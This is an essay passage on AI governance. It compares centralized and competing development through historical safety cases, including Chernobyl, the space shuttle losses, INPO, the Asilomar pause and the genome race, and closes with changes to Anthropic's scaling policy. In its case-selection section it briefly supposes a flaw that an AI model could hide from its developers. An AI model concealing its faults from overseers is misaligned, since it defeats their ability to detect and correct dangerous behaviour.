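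Both sides of the AI debate can cite this episode. Lenfle argues that the project needed powerful leaders who could see all the methods at once, and it is hard to imagine three rival companies combining theirs so quickly. But thermal diffusion was available because a group outside the project had kept working on it. People who argue for parallel research usually assume that the best method will win, but here a method that had looked unpromising proved useful in combination with the others.

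The plutonium discovery was also an easy warning to act on, because a measurement had settled the question and ignoring it would have produced a dud. Groves wanted a working bomb, so he needed to know this. He would have had less reason to welcome a warning that the bomb would work but was too dangerous to build.

### Germany surrenders and the work continues

The US government began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured papers showing that the Germans were far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December because he no longer saw a reason to be there, but hardly anyone followed him. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Los Alamos was working at full speed toward the July test. Feynman later said that it hadn't occurred to him to reconsider his work on the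 bomb.

Some of the project's scientists in Chicago, whose work was less urgent by then, did reconsider. In June a committee under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman to hold back from using it. The petition went through army channels, and Truman never saw it.

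The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it disappeared, and a national AI project might do the same. By 1945 the project had a new purpose, and the scientists who objected had no official route to the president that avoided Groves. The comparison is limited, though, because the war with Japan was still killing enormous numbers of people, which gave the government a strong reason to continue. The Chicago scientists also objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, not to a flaw that threatened the people building it. A leader who believed that an AI system might kill everyone, including the leader, would have a much better reason to stop.

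### A second weapons laboratory

In September 1952 the US government opened a rival to Los Alamos at Livermore, California. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, inventor of the accelerator used at Berkeley, had campaigned for it because they thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. But Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that it left most of its steel tower standing. The laboratory later designed a warhead small enough for submarine missiles.

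Livermore shows that a government can keep rival teams inside a centrally controlled program for decades. But its founders wanted faster progress, and it is less clear how much the rivalry improved safety in the early years. Nobody at either laboratory caught the lithium mistake before Castle Bravo. Livermore was only 18 months old at the time, and two laboratories that relied on the same nuclear data could easily make the same error.

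Mutual review became more important after the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Designers could no longer settle disagreements by testing, so they had to rely on computer models and on criticism from the other laboratory. Each laboratory now reviews the other's warheads as part of an annual assessment of their safety and reliability. A National Academies committee judged in 2015 that this peer review was generally healthy. The two laboratories share a funder, but they have separate designers and computer codes, and their staff enjoy finding faults in each other's work. Because the work is secret, outsiders cannot count how many serious errors the reviews have caught.

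### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) is the best official account of who had known about the reactor's flaws. In it, the agency's advisers revised their earlier explanation of the disaster and published a Soviet commission's report alongside their own.

The reactor was an RBMK, a type the Soviet Union had built at several power stations. It had two especially dangerous features. First, when its cooling water boiled, the steam bubbles could speed up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to stop the reaction, each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and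 the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part could slow it down. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Under some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a runaway reaction.

A 1975 accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had already shown serious weaknesses in the design. The organizations that ran the power stations shared so little information that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened or why. They did receive a new rule to shut the reactor down if the control rods still in the core had less absorbing power than 15 standard rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core and did not know that it also protected the shutdown system.

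The reactor's designers had not made the rule easy to follow either. The equipment that calculated the number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Research after the accident found that with the equivalent of seven rods in the core, the emergency system would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Engineers measured the rod flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the design, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction. In February 1984 the design institute told every RBMK station that it planned to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. Nobody put the limit into the operating instructions or fixed the rods. The IAEA's advisers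 wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those involved had assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The warning reached the designers, who could have changed the rods but did not. The operators, who had to avoid the dangerous conditions, never learned how dangerous they were. During a test on the night of the accident, the operators ran the reactor at less than a third of the planned power, with nearly all the rods withdrawn. Then one of them pressed the emergency button. The advisers could not be certain that the rods caused the explosion, but they thought the rods had probably played a decisive part.

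The Soviet commission blamed how the state had divided responsibility. A power station needed the designers' approval for every important decision, but the designers did not have to answer for the results. The nuclear regulator was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the stations and produced the electricity. Every relevant authority had approved the reactor, though it broke Soviet safety rules. The state owned and controlled everything, yet no single organization was responsible for a station's safety. A national AI project could have the same problem if one office designed the models, another ran them and neither had to answer for an accident.

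Soviet secrecy also hid the country's reactor accidents from its own engineers. Soviet submarines had several serious ones, including one on the K-19 in 1961 that killed at least eight sailors and that the government kept secret for decades. Yet the commission quotes experts from the Kurchatov Institute who said that years of accident-free military reactors had led people to believe that good instructions were enough.

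Outside reviewers were slow to find the cause of the Chernobyl accident. In August 1986, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules, but did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this explanation plausible and did not look for others. Some Western analysts, however, could not reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures and suggested that the rods had made it worse. Soviet experts admitted the flaw in 1987, and the advisers revised their account in 1992. Although the advisers were independent of the Soviet government, in 1986 they had relied on it for nearly all their information.

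They still thought the operators had made serious mistakes, including changing the test on the spot. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, disputed some of the revised findings. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but the institutes' own letters record the history of the control rods, so it doesn't depend on his word.

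### The race to the moon

During the space race, the American moon program was more centralized than the Soviet one. From 1961, a single agency, NASA, was in charge of landing people on the moon. Private companies built most of the equipment, but NASA chose the overall design and decided when to fly. The Soviet government did not approve a landing program until 1964, and it divided the work among design bureaus whose leaders were rivals for money and political favor.

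The historian Asif Siddiqi has described how a rivalry between designers hurt the Soviet moon program. Sergei Korolev, who led the moon rocket project, quarreled over which fuel to use with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to a bureau that specialized in aircraft engines. The rocket, the N1, needed 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, its builders never test-fired the whole stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one destroyed the launch pad. The Soviet Union also had less money and started later, so the rivalry was only part of the reason it lost the race to the moon.

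The American program was better at combining ideas, though an engineer had to go around the chain of command to promote one of the most important. NASA's leaders at first favored other ways of reaching the moon over sending a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. John Houbolt, who worked at one of NASA's research centers, thought they were making a serious mistake. In 1961 he wrote directly to one of the agency's top officials, who took him seriously, and NASA adopted the lunar-orbit plan the following year.

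Centralization made NASA faster, but it's hard to see a difference in safety. In January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of their Apollo capsule. Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz capsule failed. Earlier uncrewed Soyuz test flights had gone badly. Each country was hurrying because of the other.

### Challenger and Columbia

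NASA kept its central role after the moon race ended and lost two more crews, both on space shuttles. On the evening before the shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended a delay. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and leak. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objection.

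Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, was a separate company from NASA, and its engineers had correctly identified the problem before Challenger launched. But NASA was the only customer for the boosters, and it wanted to launch. Independent ownership is a weak safety check if the company depends on the organization it is supposed to warn.

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, again killing seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Early in the shuttle program, engineers had considered falling foam so dangerous that the design rules prohibited it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003). But shuttles kept returning safely after losing foam, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan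 calls this the *normalization of deviance*, a term that NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies to both the foam and Challenger's seals.

Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, and engineers were worried about the foam for most of that time. They made three requests for pictures of the wing, and the investigators counted at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported. The team that assessed the damage had more than 30 members, including safety staff. But managers never gave the team the formal status that NASA's procedures required, so it lacked a clear role and authority, according to a NASA case study (2011).

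The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting the team assessing the foam strike to show that the shuttle was in danger. The managers also refused the pictures that might have shown it. The team relied on a computer model built for much smaller debris, and noted near the bottom of a slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. The team's briefing lasted 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the flight later discussed the issue for only three minutes. Worried emails between engineers never reached those managers.

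The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also traced NASA's long failure to keep its safety staff independent. After the 1967 fire, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but their money came from the programs they were supposed to check. The Challenger commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from those programs. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority, and safety staff at the space centers still depended on the programs for money. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and a review team found a similar lack of independence in 1999. By 2003, one official at the Johnson Space Center held several overlapping safety jobs and was responsible for independently assessing his own activities.

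Congress, auditors and outside experts all told NASA what was wrong, but it had trouble keeping a check in place once budgets tightened and nobody had died for a while. This is a concern for plans to rely on legal safeguards in a single AI project, because a safeguard may remain on the organization chart long after it has stopped working.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for the schedule to set the shuttle's safety requirements and have sole power to waive them. Its main example was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program and had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years, and its leaders ask for minority opinions. Since 1996, it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger disaster.

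The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no schedule or cost pressure of its own. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the rockets and their payloads may also have differed.

Naval Reactors has a good safety record even though it is extremely centralized and much of its work is secret, which suggests that central control is not unsafe in itself. The Soviet submarine program was also military, centralized and secret, but its reactors killed sailors. Since a single body ran each program, the difference must come from how the programs worked internally or from how much money and time each had.

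### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Gibbons thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful in one way, because it draws attention to the power of individuals. A US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

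But nuclear missiles and AI models cause harm in different ways. A missile could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of a launch order. A released AI model does harm later, when many people use it for purposes its developer may never have considered. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve. Requiring a second signature on the release decision would help, but it would not give anyone control over how people used the model afterward.

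The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, while an AI developer that reaches one milestone starts on the next model. The government began the project before any private company was building atomic bombs, so it did not have to merge several rivals with products, customers and shareholders.

The nuclear analogy works better for hardware. Enriching uranium takes large factories that inspectors can find, and training a frontier model takes data centers that are also hard to hide. A government could therefore limit training with controls modeled on nuclear ones, though these would be much less useful once someone had copied the model's weights.

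### Choosing the cases

In nearly all these projects, someone inside knew about the danger before the accident. Castle Bravo is the main exception. The response seems to have depended mostly on whether the problem threatened the project's own goal. Los Alamos reorganized in two weeks because its plutonium gun would not have worked. The RBMK reactors kept producing electricity despite their flawed control rods, and the shuttles kept flying despite shedding foam. Fixing these problems would have taken time and money, and ignoring them had no serious consequences for the projects until disaster struck. An AI project would probably act fast on a flaw that made its models useless. It would be much easier to put off fixing a flaw that appeared only in rare situations or that a model could hide.

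Private companies have also had disasters after internal warnings. In 1982, Union Carbide's own engineers warned that its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, could have a serious toxic leak. Two years later, a leak there killed thousands of people. Union Carbide had many competitors, but competition did not prevent the leak.

Either side could pick cases that suit its argument. Supporters of a single AI project could cite Apollo and Naval Reactors, and opponents could cite Chernobyl and Columbia. Accidents are also overrepresented in any collection like this one, because governments investigate disasters but rarely investigate projects that run safely for years. We know about the foam problem because Columbia was lost, and other projects may have had equally serious warnings that someone dealt with quickly.

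Even accident counts do little to settle whether centralized projects are safer. The space shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, which is consistent with a true risk anywhere between about 0.2% and 5% per flight. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, Soyuz, which came out of the Soviet system of rival design bureaus, had also lost two crews, in about 110 flights. A fairer test would start with a list of dangerous projects, both centralized and competitive, compiled by someone who didn't yet know which had ended badly. It would still leave out human extinction, the outcome that matters most for AI, because no one would have survived to record a project that caused it, such as a bomb that ignited the atmosphere.

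## Historical cases of many organizations coordinating on safety

Separate organizations can cooperate on safety by agreeing to hold back or by sharing information about their failures. Organizations in some dangerous industries have shared this information for decades. Agreements among rivals to hold back are much rarer, and the most famous one lasted about seven months.

### The recombinant DNA pause

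In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in some animals, and colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment. By 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method simple enough for many laboratories to use.

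In April 1974, Berg and several other leading biologists met at MIT and drafted an open letter, which *Science* published that July. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

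This pause was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter, so the scientists furthest ahead were among those asking for the delay. Most of the researchers depended on public money, much of it from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pause also didn't affect most of their work and was meant to be temporary.

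Some money was at stake, but not much yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early cloning experiment both alarmed biologists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, which made the method famous, until 1976.

In 1939, Leo Szilard and a few other physicists asked their colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its measurements, and the effort collapsed, resuming only the following year. One refusal can end an agreement to keep results secret, because everyone can then read what was published.

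About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed to lift the pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and researchers would still put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines.

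The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though many companies said they would follow them. A race to copy the gene for insulin soon put the guidelines under pressure. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material, but the public learned of the violation only months later. Genentech built its insulin gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less than using human DNA.

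The pause did not extend to secret military research. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, but around the same time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons program. Former Biopreparat scientists say it later developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. Berg's letter had asked everyone to postpone this kind of experiment.

The pause also never had to withstand evidence of real danger. The early experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. Public interest groups had no part in the Asilomar meeting, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. In 2008, Berg doubted that anyone could repeat it, pointing out that most of the researchers in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely. Most frontier AI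 researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the owners of every other US nuclear plant, because one more accident anywhere could close all of their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared risk. The owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979 to inspect their plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the legal minimum, and INPO pushes its members to exceed it.

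INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). All 22 companies licensed to run or build US commercial nuclear plants are currently members. Teams visit each plant about every two years and compare it with standards in 15 areas. Each plant gets a written report and an overall score. Between visits, INPO staff watch the plant's data for early signs of trouble. Much of the expertise comes from other members. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan, mostly from nuclear companies, and INPO expected another 650 people to join short visits in 2025.

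Members also have to report equipment failures and other incidents promptly, and INPO warns the other members. When INPO sees a bad trend across the industry, it issues recommendations that become new standards for everyone. Members are not allowed to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage.

INPO keeps its reports confidential because it thinks plant workers would otherwise be less frank with its inspectors. But once a year, in a closed session, it shows the members' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also receives the reports, and a poor result can raise a plant's premiums. If a company ignores INPO, the institute can go to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO also makes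 sure the NRC hears about any violation of federal rules.

US law gives plant owners another reason to care about each other's safety. After a serious accident, private insurance pays first, and then every reactor's owner has to contribute. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, puts the maximum contribution at about $112 million per reactor for each accident, or about $11.6 billion across the 104 reactors running at the time. The federal government covered claims above that, so the owners didn't face the full cost of a disaster.

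This system took years to work. Some members resisted INPO for its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives left soon afterward. The industry's self-regulation, which Rees's publisher calls a surprising success, needed help at Peach Bottom from a regulator that could close the plant.

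Inspectors from the same industry can also share its mistaken assumptions. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Many engineers had assumed that the acid would dry into harmless crystals on such a hot surface, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. But sharing information did help in the end. Cracks at a South Carolina plant had led the NRC to order checks at similar reactors, and workers found the hole during those checks.

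### When the plants had to compete

From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the rest, before and after the change, and found that their safety had improved. The 2013 version of her study gives these estimates for 103 reactors:

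| Measure | Total change | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The last column shows larger improvements because the reactors also produced about 10% more electricity after the change, so they had more time in which something could go wrong.

These estimates are imprecise because the events are rare. A typical reactor, for example, had a fire about once every 14 years. Without adjusting for output, none of the changes was significant at the 5% level, and the data on unplanned shutdowns and power changes are consistent with anything from a 36% fall to a 6% rise. After adjusting for output, the falls in those events and in enforcement actions were significant.

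In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns. The improvement was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that competition made the plants safer is therefore weak, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

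The new market also brought consolidation. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that by 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Hausman tested whether reactors were safer when their owner had more of them and generally found no effect, which gives little support to merging companies to improve safety.

In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that plant owners had a financial reason to operate safely. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so each day of an unplanned shutdown costs its owner a lot of money. A regulated utility could pass some of that cost on to customers, but a company selling at market prices could not. Her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and she notes that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

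The same incentives would not protect people from an unsafe AI model. A reactor with a serious fault has to shut down, and its owner loses money until it is repaired, whereas an AI company can usually keep selling a model with a hidden fault and loses money only if it decides to stop. The power companies were also competing to run existing plants, with no reward for finishing first.

### Airlines that report their mistakes

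In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Few trusted the agency, because it could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because it had no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names before it publishes a report, and the FAA usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has since received about two million reports.

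Airlines share flight data as well as written reports. Since 2007 they have sent this data to a nonprofit organization that looks for dangerous patterns across the industry without revealing which airline the data came from. Rivals also work together after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, asks the airline, the manufacturers and the unions for technical help. It excludes their lawyers and decides the cause itself, and nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

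US airlines became far safer in these years, though better engines, navigation and training also contributed. The airlines had a strong reason to cooperate, because a crash on one can make passengers afraid to fly on any.

This system works best on failures that many people can see, and it did much less to catch a flaw in the new Boeing 737 MAX that mainly Boeing understood. Boeing developed the plane in a hurry after its rival Airbus began winning orders for a more efficient one. It added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and didn't mention the software in the pilots' manual. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing then told pilots how to respond to the fault, and the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157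 people.

After the 737 MAX's second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and most other countries followed before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. Having several independent regulators helped because each could stop flights in its own territory without waiting for the United States. A frontier AI model resembles a new aircraft more than an old one, because its developer knows far more about it than anyone else and releases a new version every few months.

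### One machine and two detectors

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, combines a central facility with independent teams, and some people have proposed a "CERN for AI". Its Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together, and two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same kinds of new particles. The detectors use different magnets and sensors, and each has about 3,000 scientists who analyze their own data. In July 2012, both teams announced that they had found a new particle with almost the same mass, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Physicists accepted the result quickly because the teams had worked separately.

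Even two independent detectors can agree by chance. In December 2015 both teams reported faint signs of another particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The signs disappeared the following summer, when the teams had collected more data. Neither team had claimed a discovery, because particle physicists require extremely strong evidence for one.

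A second instrument is also useful when the first has a fault. In September 2011, the OPERA team in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had traveled from CERN faster than light, and asked other physicists to look for a mistake. Early the next year, the team found a badly connected cable, and ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory as OPERA, measured the neutrinos traveling at the expected speed.

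But the two detector teams at the collider check each other's findings, not the safety of the collider itself. In September 2008, nine days after the collider first ran, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and stopped both experiments for more than a year. The teams also didn't vote on whether the collider was safe to switch on. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, so CERN asked a small group of physicists, several of them on its own staff, to examine the danger. They concluded that there was none, and their argument was strong: cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment to draw on.

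CERN's teams can also take their time because member governments pay for the collider, nobody sells the discoveries, and the main reward for being first is prestige. A CERN-like AI project could copy the two-team structure fairly easily, but removing the commercial stakes would be much harder.

### When a team goes ahead anyway

In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to learn which mutations could make it spread more easily between people.

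A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year. As with recombinant DNA, a small group that depended on public funders was able to stop together, but this time the dangerous experiments were already finished. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both teams published that spring and summer.

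The NIH, which had enforced the rules after Asilomar, had paid for both projects. It could have stopped the work but did not treat it as work that should be stopped. Scientists disagreed about whether the experiments were a mistake. Fouchier and Kawaoka had many defenders, who thought the results would help countries prepare for a pandemic.

The birth of gene-edited babies in China is a clearer case of one team ignoring a shared warning. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create a baby until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Nearly all his colleagues condemned him. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him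 to three years in prison.

He Jiankui had told several scientists abroad about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them. None of them stopped him or raised a public alarm. They had no obvious place to report a foreign colleague, and some felt bound to keep his confidence. The case fits the unilateralist's curse, since it took only one optimist to act. It also shows how a warning can fail to reach other organizations, just as warnings at NASA failed to reach the top of the chain of command. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had most of the equipment he used, so nobody could have watched them all.

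### The genome race

In July 2024, Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* proposed the genome project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. Governments and charities began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read all the DNA in a human cell, at an expected cost of $3 billion over 15 years. About 20 centers in six countries shared the work. From 1996, the main centers agreed to put new data online within 24 hours, so that nobody could hoard or patent it and anyone could look for errors.

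This cooperation between public laboratories did not prevent a race with a private one. In 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, later named Celera, would use a faster method to sequence the human genome in three years for a fraction of the cost. Celera could download the public data every day while keeping its own data back. The public project got more money and moved up its deadline. It also changed its plan, producing a rough draft before the finished sequence.

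The two sides jointly announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000. The public draft still had about 150,000 gaps. By 2003 the project had closed all but a few hundred of them, two years ahead of the original schedule. Competition therefore produced useful results sooner, and the main drawback was a poor first version that scientists could repair, as they did with rushed protein structures.

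A cautious public project can slow private companies in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, but in the genome race a private company, Celera, led the public project to hurry. The public genome project had no authority over Celera and would have looked foolish if it had finished second. This is worrying for AI because a cautious public laboratory could be in the same position if companies remained free to race it.

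### Which conditions hold for AI

Cooperation lasted longest among small groups of organizations that answered to someone who could punish them and that would each suffer from the others' failures. Frontier AI also has few developers, and inspectors could keep track of five in the US and a few in China. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors would have to monitor many organizations, as with fertility clinics, rather than a few, as with nuclear plants.

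The United States has no AI regulator with power comparable to the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant, and the companies that signed the White House Accord police themselves. Data center owners could do part of an insurer's job by refusing to rent computing power to a developer that failed an inspection, but some of them compete with or invest in the developers they supply.

The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO suggests why independence matters. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The industry created a safety center the next year, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. INPO, by contrast, avoids lobbying for nuclear power because it thinks that would damage its credibility.

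A frightening accident at one AI company could bring strict rules or a collapse in investment for all of them, but no law makes them pay for one another's accidents. A pool the size of the nuclear industry's $11.6 billion one would be too small to change much, since that is less than 1% of the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026. The nuclear industry organized itself after an accident that destroyed a reactor but killed nobody, and AI developers can't count on such a mild warning.

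Sharing lessons is also harder for AI companies than for utilities. Utilities sell identical electricity, and INPO can leave power market data out of what its members exchange without losing anything useful for safety. An AI company that explained how its model had failed might also reveal how it had trained the model, so it would probably not welcome a rival's engineers as inspectors. For the incidents they do report to each other, AI companies would need an intermediary like NASA in aviation, which receives reports but can't use them to compete or to punish.

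Rivalry between countries has not prevented this kind of exchange. Chinese nuclear operators belong to the same international safety association as American ones, and INPO's staff have helped new Chinese plants start up safely. But INPO says that in recent years US export controls have limited what it can share. Similar controls on AI could block the sharing of safety findings along with capability findings.

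These cases don't show that AI companies could agree to slow down. INPO and the airlines made an existing technology safer while continuing to sell it, and the recombinant DNA pause delayed participants by only a few months and cost them little money. An agreement among rivals to hold back products can also break antitrust law, for good reason. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. Companies that agree on a slower pace could just as easily agree on weaker safeguards, so someone outside the industry would need to set the terms or at least approve them.

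## What today's AI companies show

Frontier AI companies have made safety promises since 2023, and more recently they have tried several ways of checking one another's work. Their record shows how much rivals can do about safety without a law that binds them all, but not whether a single project would do better, because no country has one to compare them with.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

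Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

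Version 3.0 still includes some promises to delay, but most of them depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
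| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

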